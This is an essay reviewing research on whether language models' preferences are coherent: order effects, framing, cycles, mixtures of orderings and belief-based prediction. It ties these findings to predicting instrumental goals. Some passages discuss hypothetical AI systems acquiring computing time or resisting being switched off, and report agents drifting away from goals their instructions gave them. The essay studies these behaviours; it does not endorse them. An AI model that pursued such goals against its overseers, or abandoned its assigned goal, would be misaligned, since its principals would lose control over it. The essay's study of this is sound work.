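Some distinctions between outcomes are sensible. A man on a train may take a seat when several are free but stand when only one is left and another passenger needs it. His choices are consistent, because taking a seat that somebody else needs is a different outcome from taking a spare one. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1993 that requirements such as transitivity are empty unless something limits which distinctions we can draw. He proposed that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes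 it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule lets us count depriving somebody of a seat as a difference, but normally not an option's position on a list.

Broome's test relies on a judgment about which preferences are rational, and coherence was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. The test is also less clear when applied to machines, which could have goals that seem pointless to us. For prediction, a better test is whether the distinction between two outcomes matters to what we want to predict. Someone predicting whether a model will try to get more computing time should treat an hour of it as the same outcome however the question describes it, because the model can do the same work in that hour. By this test, a model whose choice depends on the wording is inconsistent about computing time, even if some utility function over wordings fits its answers perfectly.

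### Coherence and instrumental goals

A perfectly coherent system may have no convergent instrumental goals. Its utility function might depend only on the answer it is giving now, or assign utility 1 to whatever it was going to do anyway. Its choices would satisfy every coherence axiom, but it might have no reason to acquire money or to prevent someone from switching it off.

To derive instrumental goals, we have to add an assumption about the system's goals. Bales suggests that instrumental goals may follow if the system's goals cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. His example is a system that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever anyone wins it. Such a system could nearly always use more time and more resources. It has a reason to seek them because its goal is broad, and the axioms don't require broad goals.

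Incoherence also doesn't rule out instrumental goals. The agent with cyclic preferences about fruit may still prefer more pence to fewer whichever fruit it has, since it can spend them on swaps. The man who can't compare the egg with the album would be glad of an extra dollar with either. Similarly, computing time was useful to the model whether it was working for the library, the drug company or the chess club.

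Inconsistency undermines the prediction of an instrumental goal when it affects the system's choices about the means itself. For example, a system might choose more computing time if that option is listed first and less if it is listed second.

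## How language models' preferences are inconsistent

A language model that chooses more computing time only when that option comes first may not prefer more computing time at all. The order of the options is one of several things that can change a model's choice. Some inconsistencies still let us recover a single ranking of the options by asking more carefully, while others suggest that the model has several rankings, or none.

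### Six kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have tested models for at least six kinds of inconsistency. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | Does it violate an axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between samples | Asked the same question ten times, a model picks tea seven times and coffee three times. | No, if it has one preference and some noise. |
| Sensitivity to order or labels | It picks tea when tea is option A, and coffee when coffee is option A. | Yes, if both answers express strict preferences and position isn't part of the outcome. |
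| Framing effect | It prefers beef that is "80 percent lean" to chicken, but chicken to beef that is "20 percent fat". | Yes, if the two descriptions name the same outcome and lead to the same beliefs about it. |
| Cycle | It picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. | Yes, transitivity, if each answer expresses a strict preference and the drinks stay the same. |
| Disagreement between ways of asking | It values a mug at $10 and a pen at $6, but would pay only $1 to swap the pen for the mug. | No, since both answers favor the mug. But no single set of dollar values fits them. |
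| Context-dependent goal | It saves money in the role of a banker and bets it in the role of a gambler. | No, unless we require one ranking for all roles. |

By definition, nobody can strictly prefer both tea to coffee and coffee to tea. But a forced choice doesn't show that a preference is strict, because a model that is indifferent still has to pick one.

Variation between samples is the easiest kind to live with. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out, the usual rule for drawing a model's next word is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice with random noise. If A and B are the only possible answers, the model picks A with probability

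$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/\tau}}$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores the model computes for the two answers, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often choose. If A scores one point higher than B, the model picks it 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. The ranking is the same at both temperatures, and an observer can find it by repeating the question, but repetition doesn't help with the other five kinds of inconsistency.

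### Choices among 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences in language models comes from a large set of forced choices. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", an asteroid causing global devastation, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times. The main text reports results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although an appendix lists 28 open models.

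Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them in this way would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead started with a random selection of pairs, then added more in rounds, favoring outcomes they had rarely compared and pairs that seemed close in value.

They then fitted a utility model that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility, $m$, and a variance, $v$. To compare outcome $x$ with outcome $y$, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined noise:

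$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$

The chance of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the kayak 84 percent of the time. Each outcome has two fitted numbers, a mean and a variance, which makes about 1,000 in all. These numbers predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models.

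Larger models also had fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues drew three outcomes at random and found that the chance of a cycle in a model's preferences fell below 1 percent in the largest models. If the choices were arbitrary, with each preference settled by a fair coin, the chance would be 25 percent, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are cycles.

Other tests checked whether these utilities behave as decision theory predicts. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. In 20 small scenarios, larger models also tended to value a starting point according to where it was likely to lead. Their values fit this pattern much less well when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when working hard made a promotion less likely. This is some evidence that the models value means for the sake of ends, at least in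 what they say.

Mazeika and colleagues also let models answer in their own words, for example when asked which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This partly addresses Cherniak's worry about beliefs and desires that show up only in a questionnaire, since the models no longer have to answer with a letter. But they are still only saying what they would do, and in nearly 40 percent of cases the fitted utilities may not identify their choice.

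### Always answering A

Even large models sometimes picked the same letter after the two options were swapped. GPT-4o tended to favor A when it had no clear preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers from the two orders, so a model that always picks A counts as choosing each option half the time. They argue that the repeated letter is a learned way of expressing indifference.

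In their example, GPT-4o chooses between money and a car. It answered A in both orders of the options when the sum was $3,000, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the answers from the two orders also made the utility model much better at predicting choices it hadn't been fitted to, across many language models.

This shows that answering A in both orders doesn't rule out an underlying preference. The result is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent, because averaging would also improve the fit if the first position added a bonus to the score of whichever option is there. Suppose that a model scores the car one point above the money, and that the first position adds three points. With the car first, the car leads by four points and the model picks it 98 percent of the time. With the car second, it trails by two points and the model picks it 12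 percent of the time. The average is 55 percent, which looks close to indifference, although the model would pick the car 73 percent of the time without the bonus.

A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it answers A whichever option is listed first, for every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and every one of those sums, provided that it prefers more money to less. The published example uses only three sums, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Because forced choices don't separate the two, the finding that larger models choose more decisively isn't quite evidence that their preferences are more complete.

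Averaging over both orders of the options also affects the count of cycles. If someone offers tea or coffee, then coffee or juice, then juice or tea to a program that always picks the first option, its choices form a cycle. After averaging, the program is indifferent among all three drinks, and the cycle disappears. That is the right result if we want to know what the program values. But a trader who controls the order of the options can still take its money, so a model with few cycles after averaging may remain vulnerable to a money pump.

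Mazeika and colleagues checked whether other changes in presentation affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the labels and placed the question after long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but the published checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Also, when outcomes differ as much as an asteroid impact and a kayak, the utilities can correlate strongly even if many outcomes close in value change order between versions.

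The most widely quoted results in "Utility Engineering" include an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, calculated from the model's choices about different numbers of people. The paper notes that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked directly. It treats the forced choices as revealing values that the direct answer conceals, but the disagreement could equally mean that the two questions measure different things.

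### Portfolios and irrelevant differences

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models in a narrower setting, where it is easier to say which differences should matter. Seven were open models, whose scores they could read directly, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. It had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

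The models chose sensibly between financial portfolios. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model chose it every time. Their choices also changed smoothly as a portfolio gradually improved, and their preferences rarely formed cycles.

The models did much worse at ignoring things that should make no difference. In one test the two portfolios were identical, so an unbiased model would give each letter the same probability. In another, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, and measured whether this changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries. The scores for five of the models illustrate the pattern, with 1 as the best possible score:

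| Model | No cycles | Identical portfolios treated alike | Odds unchanged by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means that it gave one letter nearly all the probability when the portfolios were the same. This fits the suggestion that a model can repeat a letter when it is indifferent, because neither portfolio was better than the other. Favoring one letter also does no harm here, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

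Adding a third option causes more trouble. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the addition changed the odds between the other two options about fifteenfold. That need not reverse the ranking, since a model might favor one portfolio by 30 to 1 before the addition and by 2 to 1 after it. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, which matters mainly when the options are close.

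Llama's high scores are less impressive than they look, because its answers barely responded to the portfolios. A one-unit gain in utility moved Llama's score for an answer by 0.039, compared with 1.482 for Gemma. A model with weak preferences keeps its probabilities near one half whatever the options are, so it will look stable on tests that compare probabilities.

Training can produce a model that responds strongly and still treats identical options alike. Buchanan and Foster represented the value of a portfolio as

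$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. Estimates of $\beta$ ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Faced with a 6 percent return and a standard deviation of 10, or a 12 percent return and a standard deviation of 30, Qwen would favor the second portfolio and Ministral the first. They then trained two copies of Llama toward chosen values of $\beta$. Both copies came very close to their targets on new portfolios, responded much more strongly to returns than the original, and scored above 0.98 on identical portfolios. On the test with a third option, one copy improved to 0.948, but the other fell to 0.800.

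### A deadline that only one option can meet

A model can also choose badly even when the order of the options doesn't affect its choice. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 960 prompts about investments. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, while others gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet.

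Their main subject was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They report that without a deadline, it usually kept its choice when the options changed places, although in an appendix they describe the same choices as sensitive to position. With a deadline, it chose the option that couldn't pay in time 47 to 53 percent of the time. Its answers followed the position of the options, so it wasn't simply guessing. Only leading proprietary models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose an option that could meet the deadline at least 95 percent of the time, but the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

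Qwen seems to have failed to work out which option could meet the deadline, and to have chosen by position instead. Averaging over both orders would make it look indifferent between meeting the deadline and missing it. So a model that picks the same letter in both orders may be indifferent in one task and failing to reason in another. The failure of reasoning matters more for predicting instrumental goals, because a system that can't tell which means will work by the deadline may not pursue the right one.

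A model can also reason badly even if the order of the options doesn't affect its choices. A model that always chose the larger sum would pass every test for order effects, but it would choose that sum even when the money would arrive too late to meet a deadline.

### One price and another

People increasingly use language models to predict what a customer would want. This only works if the models give compatible answers to different questions about the same customer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether they do, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for dollar amounts, so the answers are about that person's preferences, not the model's own.

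They asked in two ways. One question was the most that the person would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $260 for a room listed at $200, and up to $330 for one listed at $250. The gains are $60 and $80, so the second room's price could rise by

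$(330 - 250) - (260 - 200) = 20$

dollars before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $50 when asked about the price change directly, its answers disagree by $30. If it says that the second room would have to get cheaper, they disagree about which room the person would choose.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions 15 times each, so random variation between samples can't easily explain the results. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for a set of values that would fit all the answers in a group. They found none in any of the nine groups for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, and none in four of the groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The best-fitting values left typical errors of 2 to 6 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

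In direct comparisons between the two ways of asking, the models gave detectably different amounts in 42 to 88 percent of cases. The two ways clearly supported opposite choices much less often, in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. GPT-5.5, for instance, gave detectably different amounts in 40 comparisons but reversed the choice in only one.

Qwen failed fewer tests but had the largest errors on hotels, so it wasn't necessarily the most consistent model. A model fails a test only when the disagreement is too large to be explained by noise, so a model whose answers vary more can pass more tests even if it has larger errors.

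The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever item they buy. This is reasonable for two similar hotel rooms but less so for apartments, where a high rent may leave a tenant short of money for other things. An inconsistent pair of answers could then reflect a tight budget, though that would not easily explain all the disagreements, especially for hotels. Ford and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show whether a model is less consistent than the person it answers for.

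### The same vote in different words

The largest effect of wording comes from a question about a vote. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of this question. In both versions, people choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too.

The first version says that choosing A means survival and choosing B means death if fewer than half of people choose it. The second says that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and if most choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second. The rate rose in all 11 model families, with increases ranging from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral.

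Wang and Zhang argue that the two versions are logically equivalent, and they list who survives in each case to show it. The second version doesn't cover the case where exactly half choose B, but this is a small difference. A more important problem is that a sensible choice depends on what the reader expects others to do. A reader who wants as many people as possible to live, including himself, has no reason to choose B if he expects nearly everyone to choose A, because it would only get him killed. If he expects most people to choose B, he can choose it safely and may help to save others. The second version mentions an outcome in which everyone survives, so after reading it he might reasonably expect more people to choose B.

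If everyone who read a given version answered as these models did, both expectations would come true. Leaving out refusals, B would get about 5 percent of the votes with the first wording and 77 percent with the second. The study shows that wording can have a very large effect on what models choose, but it is weaker evidence that the wording changed what they prefer. Telling the models how everyone else had voted would help show whether the wording changed their preferences or their expectations about other voters. Testing more than one pair of wordings would also help, since repeating the same prompt 20 times doesn't show how general the effect is.

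### Why the results differ

These studies are compatible, even though one finds almost no cycles and another finds that no single set of values fits a model's answers. For example, a model might rank three hotels X, Y, Z when it names prices and Y, X, Z when it compares offers directly. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but no single set of values fits both. A study that uses only one way of asking will miss this inconsistency.

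The studies also differ in how they treat the presentation of options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders to estimate the underlying preference, and Buchanan and Foster made a similar correction before looking for cycles. The test with identical portfolios measured the effect of position. A model with a clear ranking and a strong bias toward the letter A will do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

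A model's choices are also more consistent when the options differ more in value. In the earlier example, the first position is worth three points. If one option is better by one point, the model usually picks whichever comes first, but if it is better by six, the model picks it at least 95 percent of the time in either order. Many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* differ hugely in value, while the hotel study asked for exact amounts, where even a small disagreement counts as an inconsistency.

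The age of the models explains less. Most of the models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still gave incompatible prices in 2026. Time to reason may matter more, because Buchanan and Foster let models answer with only a single letter. They therefore measured only immediate choices and leave open whether the same preferences would hold after longer reasoning.

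All this suggests that predicting whether a model will seek more computing time requires asking how much the extra time is worth to it. If it is worth a great deal, a moderate effect from the order in which the options are listed probably won't change the model's choice, but that order might decide the choice if the model already has nearly enough time.

### Roles and long tasks

Assigning a model a role can change its preferences much more than changing the language and spelling did in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician, then asked it the same kind of question. The utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it expressed as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it expressed as Donald Trump.

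No axiom requires these rankings to match, since a person can also predict how two politicians would vote without sharing either one's views. But the result shows that a ranking measured without a role may be a poor guide to what the model says when it plays one. It leaves open whether the model would also act on the role's preferences.

A smaller experiment suggests that a model can be about as consistent in a role as outside it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two Qwen models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller payments now and larger ones later, first without a role and then in the role of a heroin user. The role made both models more impatient. By the usual formula for such questionnaires, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers imply that $100 in 100 days was worth about $80 today without the role and $71 with it. A single discount rate fitted 89 percent of its answers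 without the role and 85 percent with it.

An agent's goal may also shift during a task without anyone assigning it a new role. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives as they worked. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the hardest setting. But every model drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

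This result is less reassuring than the finding that GPT-4o's stated preferences hardly changed when the model was first shown long records of software work, but the two are compatible. Those records were unrelated to the preferences, while Arike and colleagues filled the context with reasons and opportunities to pursue something else. An agent digitizing a library's books might therefore keep its goal through thousands of pages of scanned text but lose it after a few dozen messages asking it to save money.

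## Rationality limited to a domain, a run or a role

An agent that digitizes books for an hour and then turns to saving money doesn't have one goal for the whole task, but it may have acted sensibly on one goal at a time. Local rationality is rationality that holds within a limited domain, run, role or component of a system, but not across the whole. One system can show several kinds at once:

- Rationality in a domain. One set of beliefs and desires predicts the system's choices about one kind of subject. A chess program picks good moves in every game and makes no choices about anything else.
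- Rationality within a run. A run is one conversation or one attempt at a task. The choices in it fit one set of beliefs and desires, though another run from the same starting text may fit a different set.
- Rationality within a role. The system's choices fit one set of beliefs and desires whenever it plays a certain character, in any number of runs.
- Rationality of a component. The system mixes several coherent rankings of its options, and each answer comes from one of them.

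Suppose a model invests cautiously on one occasion and boldly on another. If it is cautious whenever the prompt gives it the role of a banker, it is rational within a role. If the prompts were identical, but the first time it settled on caution early in its reasoning and kept to that, it is rational within a run. If it switches from one answer to the next for no reason apparent in the text, it may be mixing two rankings. A different model that invests consistently but chooses erratically about everything else is rational within a domain.

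### One belief behind sixteen answers

The best evidence for rationality in a domain concerns beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief that something is true, could predict its answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. A model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf, or read a survey experiment's materials and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

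Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked for a probability, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of these, one gave no guidance, four stated a threshold, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

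The thresholds, bets and costs match. Suppose that a bet gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. For someone who believes to degree $z$ that the patient has it, the expected gain is

$rz - (1-z)$

which is positive only if $z$ is above $1/(r+1)$. A bet that gains four points is therefore worth taking above 20 percent. The same holds for screening if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. A model that attended only to the payoffs would decide alike in both cases, and would do the same when told to act above 20 percent.

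With a complicated enough code, one number could encode any set of answers, so Smolin and Wilder allowed only a simple connection. A higher belief always had to make the action more likely, along a curve that we can write as

$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = b\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(t)]$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $z/(1-z)$. The threshold $t$ is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and $b$ is how sharply its behavior changes around that point. They estimated $b$ and $t$ for each question from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

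They scored the predictions by concordance, roughly how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve brought no detectable improvement, which is good evidence that one belief was enough.

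Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions transferred. They fitted the curve to two of the three ways of posing a decision and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then did both at once. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. So an observer who has watched a capable model decide about kidney disease can predict its votes in Werewolf fairly well, after inferring from its other answers how strongly it suspects the player. The most capable models therefore seem predictable across at least a good range of yes-or-no judgments with stated payoffs.

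### Incompatible answers from one belief

A model can give inconsistent answers and still be predictable from one belief. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.3 that a patient has kidney disease. It should accept the bet that gains four points, and recommend screening when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. But if its actual threshold is 0.2 for screening and 0.4 for the bet, with $b = 3$ for both, then by the formula it recommends screening 83 percent of the time and accepts the bet only 21 percent of the time.

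These choices are inconsistent if only the payoffs matter. An observer who knows both thresholds can still predict each choice from the same belief. If the model read a more worrying profile and its belief rose to 0.5, the observer would expect it to accept the bet about 77 percent of the time.

Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the action was a bet. They note that risk aversion could explain this, and take no position on whether it is irrational. They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. The framing effect mostly disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted.

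That result is more favorable than the one from Ford and colleagues, who found no single set of dollar values that fit GPT-5.5's answers. But Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each question have its own threshold, while Ford and colleagues required prices to agree to within the noise. Ford and colleagues also asked about preferences, whereas the prompts for the kidney and Werewolf questions usually supply the payoffs, so a model only needs to form a belief and apply a rule to it.

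This limits what the study contributes to a prediction of instrumental goals. It supports the assumptions that a capable model can form a belief about whether a means will work and will act on that belief. It provides little evidence about which goals the model has when nobody supplies them, whether they last, or what competes with them. The study also tested each decision separately, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

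### How much of a belief belongs to one run

A model may reason its way to different beliefs in two runs, even when both start from the same text. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

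About half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Suppose, for example, that answers average 30 percent after one piece of reasoning and 50 percent after another, and that each answer falls ten points above or below its average. Both averages are also ten points from the overall mean of 40, so variation between the pieces of reasoning equals variation among answers that follow the same one.

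They also ran a test with all 16 questions, in which they predicted a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after either the same piece or a different one. Answers after a different piece still predicted better than chance in most comparisons, but answers after the same piece generally predicted better, sometimes much better. Much of what a model believes about kidney disease comes from training, so all its runs share it, while the rest depends on what it has just written. Anyone predicting what an agent will do next should therefore read its reasoning, and not rely only on how the model usually judges such cases.

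### Several orderings in one model

The company board whose majority votes went in a circle had three members with perfectly coherent rankings. The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose that a model answers every question about drinks from one of three rankings, drawn at random with equal probability:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
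| 2 | Coffee | Juice | Tea |
| 3 | Juice | Tea | Coffee |

Tea is above coffee in rankings 1 and 3, so the model picks tea over coffee two times in three. It picks coffee over juice, and juice over tea, just as often. Its usual choices form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. Ramon Llull described this effect in church elections in the thirteenth century, and Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox.

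Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that this is the source of much of the inconsistency in models' choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt, with randomly chosen letters labelling the items.

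Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could have produced the choices. If it did, and the noise affects every item in the same way, a model that usually picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice must pick tea over juice at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In the example with three rankings, the model should pick tea over juice at least two times in three, but it does so only one time in three. The researchers measured how far the models' choices fell short of this requirement and did the same for simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. The models' shortfall was too large for one ranking in nearly every combination of model and task. It persisted when the researchers used only answers to one wording with the items in one order, so order effects can't be the whole explanation.

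Some of the violations were complete cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Other violations might have a less interesting cause, because even a single ranking can fail the requirement if some items' scores vary more than others. For example, three jokes might have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 8.5 for the first, which is divisive, and 0.5 for each of the others. By the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, the second joke beats the third 84 percent of the time, but the first beats the third only 75 percent of the time. Uneven variance can't produce a complete cycle, so the cycles are the stronger evidence.

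Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. In their model, a language model first draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to the scores $\theta$ that the ordering gives to the two items:

$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$

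They summarized the result as an effective number of orderings:

$k_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k}$

Two orderings used equally often give 2, while two used 90 and 10 percent of the time give about 1.4. Their estimates were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer:

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
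|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The figures near 5 probably mean only that the model has many orderings. The fit allowed at most five, and in simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

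Whether an extra ordering amounts to an extra set of values depends on the task. Human answers about whom to sacrifice split into three orderings, which look like different moral outlooks. The most common, with 59 percent of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and the next, with 26 percent, favors lawful and high-status people such as doctors. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first. But DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the nineteenth largest American city, as the third largest in orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent, and as the forty-first in its main ordering. These orderings differ about a city's size, which is a matter of fact rather than values. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion".

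The reasoning a model writes before answering might explain some of this. If the model recalls a fact that makes Denver seem large in one run but not in another, its answers will look like a mixture of two orderings, although the difference is in a belief. Chawla and colleagues didn't analyze the reasoning, but they list this as a way to check whether the orderings are real. They also say that their method can't fully distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related comparisons together.

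The mixture predicts well enough to justify its extra complexity. When they left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest on half-lives and on whom to sacrifice, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

How often a model changes ordering matters a great deal for predicting instrumental goals. Suppose that one ordering, with a weight of 70 percent, favors getting more computing time, and another favors saving money. A model that draws an ordering once per run will pursue computing time from start to finish in 70 percent of runs. If it draws again at each step, it will pursue computing time through all five steps of a plan only $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent, of the time. The study tested one comparison at a time, so it can't show which is closer to the truth. But if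 every ordering ranks more computing time above less, the mixture doesn't affect the prediction that the model will pursue computing time, however incoherent its other choices are.

### Which thing has the beliefs and desires

If a model's beliefs vary between runs and its preferences vary between roles, it may be unclear what we are ascribing them to. Interpretationism, in the wording that Smolin and Wilder quote from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, ascribes them to "a system". That could be the model (the fixed numbers that training produced), an instance (the model together with the text of a particular run) or a persona (a character that the model plays).

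The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him set aside whether its beliefs and desires are genuine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for what we talk to: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance that may run across several machines, and a thread that connects the steps of a conversation.

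The hardware is a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between machines and one machine can serve many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online essay, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines although the customer sees one cart. The model itself is also a poor candidate, because it can be helping one person write a poem while it plays chess with another, and neither aim helps us predict what it does in the other conversation.

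Congdon thinks it is futile to look for the physical location of the thing we talk to. That may be right about the metaphysics, but the choice of system affects predictions because it determines how far a goal extends and whose interests a plan would serve.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three answers the strongest. One identifies the mind with the virtual instance. When a language model processes a new word, a mechanism called attention draws on what the model computed for earlier words. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this flow of information connects the stages of a conversation somewhat as psychological connections do in a person. The other two identify the mind with a persona, either as it exists in one instance (the instance-persona view) or as something the whole model has (the model-persona view). Both draw on research into the internal structure behind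 personas, including "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that go with particular character traits.

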